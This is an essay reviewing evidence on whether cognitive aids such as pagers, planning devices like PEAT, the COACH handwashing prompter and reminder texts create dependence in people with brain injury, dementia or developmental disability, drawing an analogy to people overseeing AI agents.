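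| Phase | Days | Morning routine (minutes) | Evening routine (minutes) | Doses taken unprompted, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14 | 255 | 91 | 1.71 |
| Checklist | 14 | 249 | 76 | 2.36 |
| Baseline | 14 | 248 | 68 | 2.29 |
| Amended checklist | 14 | 237 | 58 | 2.57 |
| Baseline | 4 | 249 | 44 | 2.00 |
| Pager | 17 | 184 | 37 | 3.00 |
| Baseline | 7 | 219 | 69 | 1.86 |
| Pager and checklist | 14 | 166 | 39 | 3.00 |

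Compared with all the baseline days together, the pager shortened R.P.'s morning routine by 60.8 minutes and her evening routine by 37.5, and she took every dose. She filled in the checklists diligently, but they made no significant difference to her mornings. They shortened her evening routine by about 13 minutes, and she took roughly half a dose more each day.

R.P. went back to taking her medication at about her baseline rate as soon as the pager was removed. She took 13 of 21 doses unprompted that week, and at her earlier rate she would have taken 14. Fish, Manly and Wilson describe the week as an immediate return to baseline, but her morning routine was about halfway between the earlier baselines and the pager phase, so she may have kept nearly half of the gain in her routine for at least a week.

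Her evenings are the most awkward result. They had been getting shorter since the study began and were down to 44 minutes just before she got the pager. Once she no longer had it, they took 69 minutes. Measured from the 44, R.P. was worse off than if she had never had the pager, as we would expect if the claim about agents were right. However, the 44 is an average of only four days, and the 69 is still slightly below the 75-minute average for all the earlier baseline days. A few bad evenings could have produced the rise. This evidence is too weak to support a case for dependence, but it would be a mistake to leave it out.

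Six months later R.P. was still using the pager, but not the checklist, and the couple could accept morning invitations at short notice. She relied on the pager but probably had not become dependent on it, since she could not manage these things before she had it either.

### How a routine might take over from the pager

Fish and colleagues suggest that executive function may affect whether a period with the pager is enough to establish a routine that sustains itself. For breakfast to replace the bleep as the reminder to take tablets, the patient has to act on the message promptly and in much the same circumstances every day. Someone who hears the bleep, finishes the newspaper and then goes to look for a pen is not practising a consistent routine. Once the pager is gone, the patient also has to notice when the routine has slipped and restart it. All of this draws on executive function, so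 although the pager makes up for some weakness in it, a patient seems to need a fair amount of it to learn to manage without the pager. In their later review, Fish, Wilson and Manly conclude that people with greater executive impairment are particularly likely to need a pager long term.

R.P.'s history fits this account. If repetition were enough, five years of reminders should have made taking medication a habit, and at the follow-up she was again unreliable at it. (It's possible that she did form the habit and lost it in the years that followed.)

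Her case also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve routines. Fish, Manly and Wilson link her difficulty to *goal neglect*, the failure to act on a goal one understands and remembers. On the theory they use, everything around us competes for attention, and a healthy brain gives the most weight to whatever is most relevant to the current goal. Brain damage makes this weighting unreliable, so the television holds her attention when it is time to take her tablets. A bleep would shift her attention to the tablets only for a moment, and the benefit would end when the bleeps stopped.

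R.P. did have routines. She washed 33 parts of her body in order, and did so automatically. She had trouble starting the useful routine and stopping the useless one. Perhaps executive function matters less for building a routine than for choosing between routines when the choice is no longer made for the patient.

Patients with good executive function could also have kept their gains by arranging a substitute before the pager went back, such as a pill box, an alarm clock or a phone call from a sister. That takes planning, so it would produce the same correlation, and the diaries would record the same successes. The difference matters for oversight because a patient who finds a substitute has kept some ability to solve a new problem, while a patient with a routine may have kept only the routine. Researchers could tell the two apart by moving the tablets from nine o'clock to eleven. Patients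 who depend on a routine should start missing them, while patients who have set up an alarm can reset it.

### Recovery, age, carers and the voice of the pager

Natural recovery does not explain why the stroke patients did worse. Many people's memory improves in the first year after a stroke. The Cochrane review cites estimates that 23% to 55% of people have memory impairment at three months and 11% to 31% at one year. The stroke patients had been injured more recently than the head-injury patients, so if anything they should have had more recovery ahead of them, which would have raised their scores after the pager was taken away. Recovery also explains little of the benefit that the head-injury patients kept, as the waiting group in the trial by Wilson and colleagues showed.

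Age is harder to rule out. Within the head-injury group, the correlation remained after controlling for age. But the stroke patients were older, and if older people take longer to form habits, seven weeks with a pager may have been too short for them. To find out, researchers would need stroke and head-injury patients of similar ages, or a trial that varied how long people kept the pager.

The carer's involvement is a problem mainly in R.P.'s case, because J.P. kept the diary. In *Paging equals functionality*, a commentary published alongside the study, Grafman (2008) asks what part J.P. played in the pager's success and whether he could have biased the results. The medication score was especially open to bias because it depended on whether J.P. had to prompt R.P. If he waited a little longer before speaking when he knew a message was due, the score would improve without any change in her.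 Grafman proposes repeating the study outside the home, with staff who rate the patient without knowing which aid she is using. The checklist results are somewhat reassuring, because J.P. presumably hoped the checklist would work too, yet he recorded almost no effect on the mornings.

Carers may also have helped the head-injury patients to keep their gains. But this would explain the correlation with executive function only if carers gave the most help to the least impaired patients, and it seems more likely that they gave the most help to the most impaired.

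J.P. thought the pager worked because R.P. experienced its messages as coming from somebody else, a "friendly helper", whereas the organiser's messages came from herself. This would explain why the organiser failed, and perhaps the checklist too, but R.P. and J.P. drew up the pager's schedule themselves, which weakens the theory. The pager also differed from the checklist in simpler ways. It made a loud noise and interrupted R.P. in the middle of activities, while she probably looked at the checklist between them. The study can't separate these explanations. A trial could, by giving R.P. an organiser that bleeped just as loudly and having somebody else enter the messages.

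Even if J.P. was right about his wife, an outside voice explains only why people lose the benefit when the messages stop, not why some patients carried on without them. The most natural explanation for those patients is still that their routine had become self-sustaining. It is almost as plausible that they made their own substitutes for the messages, and nobody has ruled that out.

### Keeping a routine and planning something new

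A person can keep a routine without being able to plan anything new. For example, a man who has taken his tablets at breakfast for years might be prescribed another drug that he must take on an empty stomach, two hours apart from the others. His routine won't help him fit this in. He has to rearrange the morning, perhaps move breakfast, and notice that the new schedule won't work on Thursdays because he leaves early for the day centre.

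The pager studies measured whether patients carried out their routines. J.P.'s diary, for example, covered two familiar sequences and three daily doses. A message such as "Bath time" prompted R.P. to carry out a whole series of steps, not just a single action like swallowing a tablet, but R.P. already knew those steps. Fish and colleagues examined whether patients' executive function might explain who kept the gain, but not whether the pager had changed their executive function.

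Someone overseeing an AI agent is more often like the man with the new drug, because a habit of checking dates and totals will not reveal the missing inn. The Hotel Test comes closer than anything in the diaries to measuring what the overseer and the man both need, since people must divide their time among jobs they have not practised. Researchers could begin to find out whether the pager changed more than patients' routines by giving them this fifteen-minute test before they received it and again after they returned it.

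## Devices that plan the day or guide each step

The man with the new drug needs his morning rearranged, which a pager cannot do. PEAT (the Planning and Execution Assistant and Trainer), a pocket planner for people whose brain injury or illness made it hard to organise a day, could do some of this. Another device, COACH, monitored people with dementia as they washed their hands and gave them the next step when they got stuck. These are the clinical aids closest to today's AI agents, because their software decided what the user should do next.

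### A planner that came from robotics

PEAT's inventor, Richard Levinson, was a NASA contractor who wrote artificial intelligence software that let spacecraft and robots change their plans when something unexpected happened. According to NASA (2007), he discovered neuropsychology by accident, when a course programme arrived in the post for the previous tenant of his flat. People with frontal lobe damage often have trouble adapting their plans to unexpected events, and in 1996 Levinson founded Attention Control Systems to sell a version of the software for patients.

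The user or a carer first entered the day's activities, each with an earliest start, a latest stop, a minimum duration and an expected duration. *Assistive Technology for Cognitive Disorders* (2006), a set of slides from the company, Attention Control Systems, gives the example of a lunch that takes 45 minutes, can happen at any time between noon and two, and has a priority of three. PEAT put these "floating" tasks in order and cued the user to start and stop each one. If something overran, it replanned the rest of the day.

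In NASA's example, the user plans to have breakfast with a relative until 10:30, stop at the bank and see a film at noon. Breakfast and the film have priority, and the bank errand has no fixed time. When breakfast runs late, PEAT moves the errand to another free slot, so the user gets to the film and doesn't forget the bank.

PEAT therefore took over ordering and scheduling tasks, remembering to start them, and rearranging them when the plan changed. The user or carer still chose the goals and generated the steps. PEAT did less than an agent does, but somebody might still need to check some of its decisions. Suppose the user was going to the bank for cash to pay for the film. If nobody had specified that the bank must come first, the new schedule would look fine but be wrong. Users with milder impairments could delay, skip or reschedule what PEAT proposed. Carers could restrict the most impaired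 users to a screen that showed one event at a time, which was less confusing but hid any change in the order.

*SOLO*, by Simpson, LoPresti and colleagues, describes a similar device, Solo, whose software rescheduled the day and, if a step took too long, presented it differently or offered another way to do it. Breaking a task into steps was the hardest part of planning to automate at the time. A carer had to write the steps beforehand, and the developers found it a major challenge to give carers a simple way of doing so. Carers who used Solo for months would have had plenty of practice at breaking down tasks, which nobody gets when an AI agent writes the steps.

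### The developers' warning, and their remedy

Levinson and four colleagues raised the worry about reliance themselves in *Integrating Sensing and Cueing for More Effective Activity Reminders* (Modayil, Levinson and colleagues, 2008), where they wrote that a user's executive function "could deteriorate through excessive reliance on reminders". They offered no evidence for this. Their claim is close to the one about AI agents, though they made it eighteen years earlier and about a much weaker planner. Taken literally, it is less plausible than a claim about losing a skill, because executive function is a basic ability and R.P.'s test scores had mostly held up. The developers' other phrase, "learned dependency", better fits the loss of a skill or habit.

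They were mainly concerned about unnecessary reminders. The original PEAT relied on users to report what they were doing, so it cued them at the beginning and end of every activity, and they had to answer each time. Someone who forgot one activity in ten still had to answer twenty cues for every ten activities.

Modayil and colleagues' remedy was to let PEAT detect what the user was already doing. The user wore a bracelet that read radio tags on household objects, such as a mug or a cereal bowl. Pressure mats and satellite positioning supplied the user's location. The software kept a probability for each activity and updated it with every reading:

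new probability of an activity ∝ probability of that reading during the activity × probability of the activity just before the reading

The last term allows for the chance that the user has just switched from one activity to another. In an invented example, PEAT puts the probability of making tea at 50%, making cereal at 40% and fetching the newspaper at 10%. The bracelet then detects the milk. If milk accounts for 20% of readings when people make tea, 30% when they make cereal and none when they fetch the newspaper, the probabilities become 45% for tea, 55% for cereal and zero for the newspaper. Tea and cereal are too close, so PEAT would treat the activity as ambiguous and wait. If the next reading is the bowl, which the bracelet rarely detects when people make tea, cereal becomes almost certain, and PEAT can drop its reminder to start breakfast.

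The developers tried this on a sample morning routine of making tea, making cereal and getting the newspaper. Without sensors, PEAT gave six cues, one at the start and one at the end of each activity. With sensors and a competent user, it gave none, though it would still cue a user who stalled. When a simulated user went for the newspaper without having touched his cane, PEAT reminded him to take it. These were demonstrations using probabilities the developers had set by hand, so they show that the design can work but not that it helps patients remember better.

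The remedy works well for remembering to start, because a competent user begins the tea unprompted and so keeps practising. It does much less for planning, because PEAT still arranges the day however few cues it gives. A user could go a month without a cue and never have to decide whether the bank should come before the film. Sensing does not make anyone practise remembering, either, since a user who knows that PEAT will eventually give a cue can wait for it. A growing share of activities begun only after a cue would be an early sign of dependence, which PEAT's records could have revealed.

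Fewer cues also make silence harder to interpret, as with the pagers that failed without their wearers' knowledge. Modayil and colleagues' partial answer was that PEAT could vibrate when it detected a new activity, which would show users that it was working without requiring a reply. They also saw that sensor-based cues would be less predictable, and that wrong cues could make users lose trust in PEAT.

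Autominder, a planner for older people with memory problems, also held back needless reminders. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) describes how it scheduled tasks such as taking medication around the user's favourite television programmes and daily walks. It used sensors to follow what the user was doing, and did not remind people of tasks they had already done. Modayil and colleagues said its developers had not yet shown that the sensing improved the cues. Skipping reminders for completed tasks gives users the same limited protection against over-reliance as PEAT's sensors, because they can still remember tasks themselves but Autominder plans when to do them.

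### What the trials of electronic planners measured

Modayil and colleagues mention two trials. The first, a three-year randomised trial of PEAT with 100 people in the United States, had just finished. They report that preliminary results showed benefits over pen-and-paper schedules, but they don't give the size of the benefits or the measures used. These results don't show whether people who used PEAT could still plan without it.

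The second was a similar study at Maastricht University in the Netherlands, reported in *Effectiveness of an electronic cognitive aid in patients with acquired brain injury* (2013). One group used a customised handheld computer, and the other received usual care with paper aids. Both groups got significantly better at achieving their individual goals, with no significant difference between them after eight or sixteen hours of training. The paper concludes that the device was as effective as paper aids, a stronger claim than the data support. The Dutch trial register, in Onderzoek met mensen's *NeuroCue, a randomized controlled study* (2008), lists an enrolment of 140, but the published trial had 34 participants. If they were split about evenly, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference, of about one standard deviation.

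Like the pager diaries, goal attainment does not show who did the planning. The closest thing to a test of unaided ability was a set of basic cognitive tests. According to the register, the researchers planned to give these before and after the treatment but did not expect improvement. Such tests measure only basic abilities, so neither trial seems to have measured unaided planning.

If a paper diary works as well as a device, that is a small argument for the diary, because patients who keep one have to plan the day themselves and so would get practice at planning. Patients who can't keep a diary would not benefit.

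A wider review, *Cognitive Function and Assistive Technology for Cognition* (Gillespie, Best and O'Neill, 2011), covered 91 studies and concluded that technology had effectively supported planning and time management, among other functions. Technology can provide this support whether users' own planning gets better, gets worse or stays the same.

### How COACH guided people through handwashing

COACH took over less of the day than PEAT but supervised the user much more closely. Mihailidis and colleagues, who developed it in Toronto, chose handwashing as its task because it is fairly safe and because people with dementia often have trouble starting it and planning the steps. They counted five essential steps: turning on the water, using soap, rinsing, turning off the water and drying. The first two could come in either order.

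A camera above the basin tracked the user's hands and the towel by their colour. The software used these positions to estimate the probability that the user was at each point in the task, much as PEAT's sensors did for breakfast. It also estimated how severe the user's dementia was and how responsive they were that day, neither of which a camera can see. A table then gave the best action for each estimate. COACH could wait, give a simple spoken prompt, give a more specific one, add a video of the step, or call the carer. For turning on the water, the simple prompt addressed users by name, reminded them that they were washing their hands and asked them to turn the water on. The more specific prompt suggested turning the silver knobs.

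In the study, the carer still started the task by bringing each person to the basin and asking them to wash their hands. More recent work suggests that this step is hard to hand over to a device. *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* (Cannings, Brookman and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts on tablets in people's homes. Breaking a task into smaller steps generally made the prompts more useful, but people still often needed a carer to get them started.

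Mihailidis and colleagues tested COACH with six residents of a care home, five with moderate dementia and one with severe. Each washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, 40 times in all. They did the first and third sets of ten washes without COACH, and the second and fourth with it. Without COACH, the carer helped as she normally would. With it, she watched from the hallway and came in if COACH called her or she thought she was needed.

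The people with moderate dementia did 11% more steps without the carer when they had COACH, an increase from 4.4 to 4.9 out of five. They also needed 60% fewer interactions with her according to the paper's summary, or 66% fewer according to its detailed results. A step counted as independent if the person did it without *human* help, even when COACH had just told them to do it. Some of this independence was therefore reliance on a machine instead of a carer. That is still very useful to a tired carer, or to anyone who would like to use a bathroom alone.

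### What happened when COACH was removed

The table gives each person's averages for the four phases in order: before COACH, with it, after its removal, and with it again.

| Participant | Steps done without the carer, out of 5 | Carer interactions per wash |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 73 | 5.0, 5.0, 4.9, 5.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.2, 0.0 |
| Woman, 92 | 3.6, 5.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 2.6, 0.0, 1.4, 0.0 |
| Man, 81 | 3.3, 4.1, 3.8, 4.9 | 4.4, 2.6, 3.8, 0.3 |
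| Woman, 87 | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.3, 0.0 |
| Woman, 89 | 4.6, 5.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 1.9, 1.3, 2.2, 2.6 |
| Woman, 88 (severe dementia) | 0.1, 1.8, 0.6, 0.9 | 14.1, 10.6, 16.2, 20.6 |

Performance rose with COACH, fell when the researchers removed it and rose again when they brought it back. Mihailidis and colleagues concluded that people improved because they were using the device, not because they had learned the activity. The averages for the five people with moderate dementia mostly support this. After the device was removed, they kept a little under half of their improvement in steps and about a fifth of their improvement in carer interactions. Nearly all of the improvement they kept came from the 92-year-old woman and the 81-year-old man. By then both had washed their hands twenty times in the same room, so the repetition may have helped them, rather than COACH.

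The other three needed slightly more help after COACH than before it, which is consistent with the claim about agents, but the differences were only two or three extra interactions over ten washes. Two people who scored the same videos also agreed less on the number of interactions than on the number of steps. Ordinary day-to-day variation could easily explain the increase.

Dementia makes these results harder to interpret because it usually gets worse, so a person can fall below baseline without the device having done any harm. This seems to have happened to the woman with severe dementia. She did 1.8 steps alone in her first phase with COACH and 0.9 in her second, with the same device and basin. Her score on the MMSE, a standard test of mental state, fell from 5 to 3 out of 30 during the study. Worsening dementia explains the other five people's results less well over these eight weeks,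 because four scored higher on the test at the end and the fifth lost one point.

Second, dementia impairs learning itself. If people who have great difficulty learning anything new don't learn handwashing from a prompter, that is weak evidence about what prompts would teach people with healthy memories. The study also can't show whether a prompter prevents learning, because the participants might have learned nothing without it.

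Mihailidis and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the women aged 73 and 87, who could already wash their hands well at the start. Because COACH did not make them worse, the researchers suggested that people could have it from the early stages of dementia "without any negative effects". Two people and twenty washes each are far too little evidence for this. Handwashing is also among the most practised routines anyone has, and these women still did it themselves every day while COACH mostly just monitored them, so losing the skill would have been more surprising than keeping it.

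The prompts may explain only part of the improvement, and some of it may have come from delaying help. Over about 100 washes with COACH, the five people with moderate dementia did some 50 more steps without the carer than they would have at their earlier rate, but they completed only 25 steps in response to a correct prompt. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH may also have helped by giving people time to try a step, since they sometimes carried on correctly after a pause that most carers would not have sat through. In the phases without COACH, whenever the carer stepped in early, the person also lost a chance to score an independent step.

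### What users did when COACH was wrong

Mihailidis and colleagues judged about 78% of COACH's actions to be clinically correct. In most of these, the user was doing fine and COACH gave no prompt. It gave 147 prompts that people needed and 152 that they did not, which is more than one needless prompt per wash.

Over a third of COACH's needless prompts told people to use the soap when they had already finished washing, usually while they were drying their hands. The developers had made the system's estimate drift back towards unwashed hands after several seconds, in case it had wrongly registered the task as complete. As a result, anyone who dried slowly was told to start again and had to notice that the prompt was wrong.

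Users ignored 89% of the wrong prompts, but they also failed to complete the step after 80% of the correct ones, so the first figure is little evidence of good oversight. The 89-year-old woman regularly left out the soap and used it only when a human asked. She often replied to COACH, "No thank you, I don't want to".

Some people did recognise the errors. Three told COACH that they had already done the step. The 87-year-old woman would ask what she had done, then tell it to "Shut up". The 81-year-old man was the most compliant, responding to 34% of all prompts, right or wrong. When he followed a wrong prompt, he often went back to an earlier step and became confused, and the carer then had to help him more than usual.

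The man had the highest score of the six on the test of mental state, with an average of 20 against the woman's 13, but she could wash her hands without help and he could not. We would expect this if catching a bad instruction depends more on skill at the particular task than on general ability. With only two people, it could just as well be a difference in temperament, and the woman may not have needed much skill to tell the machine to shut up.

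COACH also failed to give a prompt on 18 occasions when somebody needed one. These misses upset people less than the needless prompts did, but they disrupted the task more. The person usually could not finish alone afterwards, even if COACH recovered and gave the right prompt, and COACH often had to call the carer. Users could object to a needless prompt, but when COACH missed a mistake, they had to notice both the mistake and the missing prompt, and the people who needed COACH most were the least able to notice either.

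## Dependence on prompts and ways to reduce it

The 89-year-old woman in the COACH study used soap only when a human asked her to. She may have come to depend on being asked, she may have needed the reminder because dementia made her forget the soap, or she may not have wanted any, which is what she told COACH. An observer could not tell which explanation was right by watching her or counting the prompts she received.

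### A test for dependence

Someone who buys reading glasses at 45 will probably read worse without them at 55 than she did before she bought them. It is tempting to blame the glasses. But people of her age who never bought any also struggle with small print by then, because the lens of the eye stiffens with age. A test for dependence therefore has to compare users' unaided performance after a period of use with their unaided performance before it, and also with that of similar people who never had the aid:

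loss caused by the aid = change in people who never had it − change in users

Everyone takes the test without an agent's help. As an invented example, suppose that experienced travellers score 70 out of 100 on planning a trip, and 65 after a year of using an agent, while similar travellers who don't use one fall from 70 to 68. The agent then accounts for three points of the five-point drop. Beginners might rise from 30 to 35 with an agent and from 30 to 50 without one, so those who used the agent improved but ended up 15 points lower than they would have without it.

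How often people use an aid does not determine whether they depend on it. A cook who knows a dish by heart may still prefer to follow the recipe every time, but would cook it just as well without it. R.P.'s reliance on her pager was probably justified, and would be even if she needed it for life. Nobody can make the second comparison for one person, though, because we can't observe how R.P. would have done if she had never had a pager.

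A learner who waits for a prompt to do what she can already do is harder to classify. Suppose a girl could not do the laundry before she had lessons, and now does it perfectly when her father says "laundry" and never otherwise. Her unaided score was zero before and is zero now, so comparing the two shows no loss, though comparing her with children who learned without such prompts might. The zero also understates her skill, because she knows how to do the laundry and only fails to start. To find this out, a tester has to give her a reason to act and make it clear that no prompt is coming. It also helps to repeat the test after a few days without the aid, because someone who is only rusty may recover in that time.

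### How learners come to wait

Behaviour analysts, who teach skills by managing what comes immediately before and after an action, call the girl's problem *prompt dependence*. Gorgan (2017), in *An Assessment of Treatment Options for Pre-existing Prompt Dependence in Children*, uses a 1993 definition in which the learner has acquired the skill but consistently fails to use it before the prompt. The teacher wanted an ordinary cue, such as a full laundry basket, to replace the prompt, but it never did.

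Gorgan describes a child who asks for milk only when an adult says "What do you want?" The question contains no hint of the answer, so the child must already know it. One explanation is that lessons with prompts reward waiting, because a child who does nothing can count on getting a prompt, following it and earning praise.

Teachers try to prevent this by fading, which means reducing help as the learner manages more alone. There are three common ways to do it.

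*Most-to-least prompting* begins with as much help as the learner needs to get the step right. For the laundry, the teacher might guide the girl's hand to the detergent. Once she does the step reliably with that help, the teacher only demonstrates it, later only points, then only says a word, and finally gives no help. The girl makes few mistakes this way, but may get help for longer than she needs it.

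*Least-to-most prompting* gives the learner a chance to act alone at every attempt and adds help only if she doesn't. When Gorgan used it to assess children, the experimenter set the task and waited five seconds. If nothing happened, the experimenter gave a spoken prompt such as "Get a fork", waited five more seconds, pointed at the fork, waited again and then demonstrated. COACH escalated its help in much the same way. In *Building Independence through Self-Prompting with Technology*, Reinecke (2019) describes this as the method special educators use most, and cites earlier researchers who considered it the most likely to cause prompt dependence. That is plausible, since a learner who does nothing for fifteen seconds is shown the whole answer.

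*Time delay* keeps the prompt the same and changes when it comes. The teacher gives it immediately at first, then after one second, then after two, giving the learner more time to act unprompted. Gorgan describes a 1984 experiment on assembly tasks that compared a delay growing by a second at a time with an unlimited one, in which the trainer prompted only after an error. The unlimited delay led to the most errors but took the least training time. The time saved is more likely to justify the extra errors when they can be undone, as with a badly assembled gadget, than when they can't, as with a double dose of medication.

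No method of fading prompts is clearly the best. *A Review of Prompt-Fading Procedures* (Cengher, Budd and colleagues, 2018) covered 46 experiments that compared at least two methods. All the methods generally worked, and the quickest kind of teacher prompting varied between studies. Changing the materials, for example by putting the right object closer to the learner, worked better than prompting the learner's response.

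These experiments mostly concern teaching a new skill, and plenty of evidence shows that prompts help with that. Sam (2024), in *EBP Brief Packet*, counts 140 studies of prompting with autistic children and young people. But Gorgan knew of only one earlier study, with one participant, on curing prompt dependence once it has developed.

### Three remedies, four children

Gorgan compared three remedies in four children with autism or another developmental disability. Each child needed a prompt in at least 80% of attempts at the chosen task. For one child, Ralph, the tasks were household chores. The other three had to describe what a toy animal was doing, such as "frog jumping". They could name the animal and the action separately, but combined them only after hearing somebody else do it.

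- With *differential reinforcement*, a correct response without a prompt earned praise and a treat, a token or time with a toy. A prompted one earned only praise.
- With *prompt fading*, both earned the full reward, but the prompt shrank from "frog jumping" to "frog ju" and then to "fr".
- With an *extended response interval*, the experimenter waited ten seconds instead of five and never prompted. Correct responses earned the full reward.

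Each remedy was used with a different chore or set of toys, and one additional chore or set had no remedy. Gorgan counted a task as mastered after two consecutive sessions with at least 80% correct responses without prompts. The table shows how many sessions mastery took.

| Child | Differential reinforcement | Prompt fading | Extended response interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph, 16 | Not mastered | 8 | 4 |
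| Benny, 14 | 6 | Not mastered | Not mastered |
| Mario, 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Finn, 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Ralph did best when the experimenter waited and kept quiet. He had not learned to make a microwave meal with differential reinforcement, but he mastered it in two sessions once the experimenter stopped prompting and waited longer, so he evidently knew how to do it. Benny rarely described the toys correctly in the silent condition. When the experimenter switched those toys to differential reinforcement, he improved and then stalled, and he needed another 45 sessions with error correction added. He had probably not learned the descriptions beforehand, which would explain why he did badly without prompts.

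Gorgan concludes that the best remedy depends on the learner. It may also have depended on the task, because each remedy was paired with a different task. Finn also mastered the untreated toys, in three sessions, so his progress can't be credited to any of the remedies.

Silence alone was not enough for Ralph either. He did little unaided at baseline, when the experimenter also gave no prompts. The silent condition added five seconds and a better reward. The reward had not worked while prompts were still available, so he may have needed both a reason to start and no prospect of help.

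### Prompts that people manage themselves

Reinecke takes the opposite view of fading, arguing that people who set and control their own prompts never need to remove them. Most of us cook from recipes, which are a kind of prompt, and nobody considers that a problem. Most of us also depend on doctors, but we choose the doctor, make the appointment and decide what to do about the advice. Reinecke worries instead about prompts that need another person to be there.

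Some people drop their own prompts when they no longer need them. Reinecke cites a study in which three teenagers with autism cooked with a handheld computer that offered text, pictures or video on request. All three became more independent and gradually stopped using the prompts.

This is a good argument about independence from other *people*, which is how Reinecke defines independence. By that definition, someone who could not plan a weekend without an AI agent would still be independent. The argument also assumes that people will keep using the prompts they set, but R.P. gave up the organiser she programmed herself.

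Setting one's own prompts has an advantage that Reinecke does not stress. A man who sets an alarm for the bins still has to work out that they need to go out, and when, as does someone who keeps a paper diary.

### Five researchers and a silent chatbot

*Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System* (Bolpagni, Piffer and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week diary study in which five digital mental health researchers used a stress-management chatbot. The chatbot offered exercises of under five minutes, such as controlled breathing or imagining one's best possible self. In the first week it sent one each weekday in the format the user preferred. In the second it was set to use a format they did not prefer, and in the third it sent a daily message inviting them to pick an exercise themselves. At the start of the fourth week, all the scheduled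 messages were switched off overnight.

Within two days, four of the five had essentially stopped using the chatbot. The fifth, a designer who had drafted many of the exercises, kept using the breathing exercise and deliberate walks when she was tense. Bolpagni and colleagues wrote that the first three weeks had "trained dependence, not independence".

By the test above, this was probably not dependence. Before the study the five already dealt with stress in other ways, such as running, walking the dog and singing in the car, and they kept doing so throughout. On a standard questionnaire, nobody reported more stress at the end of the month than at the beginning, and two reported clearly less. The four seem to have lost a habit of opening the chatbot, not an ability. They had kept up the habit partly out of curiosity and duty, and had often found the chatbot's exercises slower and more effortful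 than what they did anyway.

Five people were too few to prove much. Even in a random sample of users, a result of four out of five would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from 28% to 99%. This sample was not random, because all five had co-written the paper and one had built the chatbot. The silent week also came last for everyone, so boredom could have produced the same drop, and no comparison group kept its reminders or lost them gradually. Bolpagni and colleagues say they cannot attribute the decline solely to dependence on reminders. They recommend gradually withdrawing the prompts as people learn the exercises, which is sensible, but they have not tried it.

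The study does show that a series of reminders may have little lasting effect when people have no other reason to do the activity. A researcher who stops doing smiling exercises just has more time for things like playing on the Xbox, whereas a patient who stops taking tablets gets ill.

### Goal management training

The reminders discussed so far mostly contained instructions about what to do. A *content-free cue* is only a signal to stop and review one's goals. It helps people who know how to do such a review, so researchers usually teach that first, with some version of *goal management training*.

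*Rehabilitation of executive functioning* (Levine, Robertson and colleagues, 2000) describes the training in five stages. People learn to stop and take stock, define the main task, list the steps, learn the steps, and check whether what they are doing matches the goal. If it doesn't, they return to the first stage. The training is meant for the kind of goal neglect that kept R.P. at the basin. In one of the paper's examples, a woman begins to tidy her flat for visitors, finds an unanswered letter and spends an hour writing a reply.

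They randomly assigned 30 people with head injuries to about an hour of this training or an hour of unrelated exercises, such as reading mirror writing. Before and after, everyone did three paper tasks that required them to keep several instructions in mind. On a proofreading task, the trained group made about as many errors as before, while the other group made more. On a task that involved sorting people by age and sex, the trained group made fewer errors. The groups did not differ in accuracy on the third task.

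The published statistics imply effect sizes (*f*) of about 0.48 for proofreading and 0.45 for sorting, both above the conventional threshold of 0.4 for a large effect. The sorting result is more convincing, because the trained group had practised proofreading with feedback during the lesson. But everyone took the second set of tests in the same session as the training. The results show that an hour's instruction can make people more careful soon afterwards, but they don't show a lasting change in everyday behaviour.

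### Telling people to stop and think

Manly, Hawkins and colleagues (2002), in *Rehabilitation of Executive Function*, tested content-free cues on the Hotel Test, which gives people fifteen minutes for five jobs. Ten patients with brain injuries took the test with and without occasional tones that interrupted them and reminded them to think about their overall goal. Without the tones, they did worse than healthy people of similar age and IQ, often because they got stuck on one job. With the tones, they improved significantly and no longer differed significantly from the healthy group on important measures. With only ten patients, a fair-sized difference could have gone undetected, but the result suggests that they could divide up their time when prompted to think about their goal.

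Fish, Evans and colleagues (2007) tested this in daily life in *Rehabilitation of executive dysfunction following brain injury*. They asked 20 people with brain injuries to phone a voicemail service at four set times a day for ten days. The participants first learned to pause and go over their goals whenever they saw the word "STOP!" On five of the days, chosen at random, they received eight texts containing only that word, and they did markedly better on those days. The texts could not have worked as alarms, because none came within an hour of a call time.

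Rous (2011), in *Rehabilitation of Prospective Memory in Paediatric Acquired Brain Injury*, repeated the design with seven teenagers. They too did better as a group on days with texts, and the effect was statistically significant for four of them individually.

Comparing days with and without texts is a good way to show that the texts had an effect, but it measures their lasting effects poorly. If people had learned to review their goals unprompted, they would also have done well on the days without texts, and the measured effect would have shrunk. The differences in both studies show that the habit had not fully carried over from one day to the next.

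*A randomized controlled trial of Assisted Intention Monitoring (AIM) for the rehabilitation* (Gracey, Fish and colleagues, 2017) is the largest of these tests of the idea. It enrolled 74 people with brain injuries, 59 of whom completed it. The treatment was two sessions of goal management training, followed by three weeks with eight "STOP" texts every working day. The control group had sessions of the same length, in which they were given information about brain injury and played Tetris, and then received eight texts a day with a request to ignore them. For the next three weeks, the control group had the treatment and the group treated first got no texts.

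The main measure was the share of each day's intentions that people achieved. These intentions included their own plans and some phone calls. People achieved 3.7 percentage points more of them in the treatment periods than in the others (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 7.4, *f* = 0.28), or roughly one extra intention in every 27. Completion of the phone calls, which the researchers could check, was 7 points higher (*f* = 0.41).

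The result looks weaker after the first three weeks, when the comparison was simplest. When people are counted by the group they were assigned to, the treated group was ahead by one point, with an interval from 9 points behind to 11 ahead. Gracey and colleagues point out that they had not recruited enough people for this comparison, but it is the only one in the trial between people who had just had the treatment and people who had never had it.

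The main analysis also counts a drop after the texts stop as evidence that they worked. If some people had become dependent on the texts and did worse without them than they had at the start, the treatment would look more effective. This may have happened with the phone calls of the stroke patients, who seemed to lose more when the texts stopped than they had gained while receiving them. However, only about ten stroke patients had the treatment first, and Gracey and colleagues treat the finding as tentative.

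The researchers concluded that any benefit for the whole group was detectable only while people were getting texts. Scores on the Hotel Test, which people took without cues, did not change. The texts seem to have helped people work around their difficulties without reducing them, as the pager did for the stroke patients in the 2001 trial.

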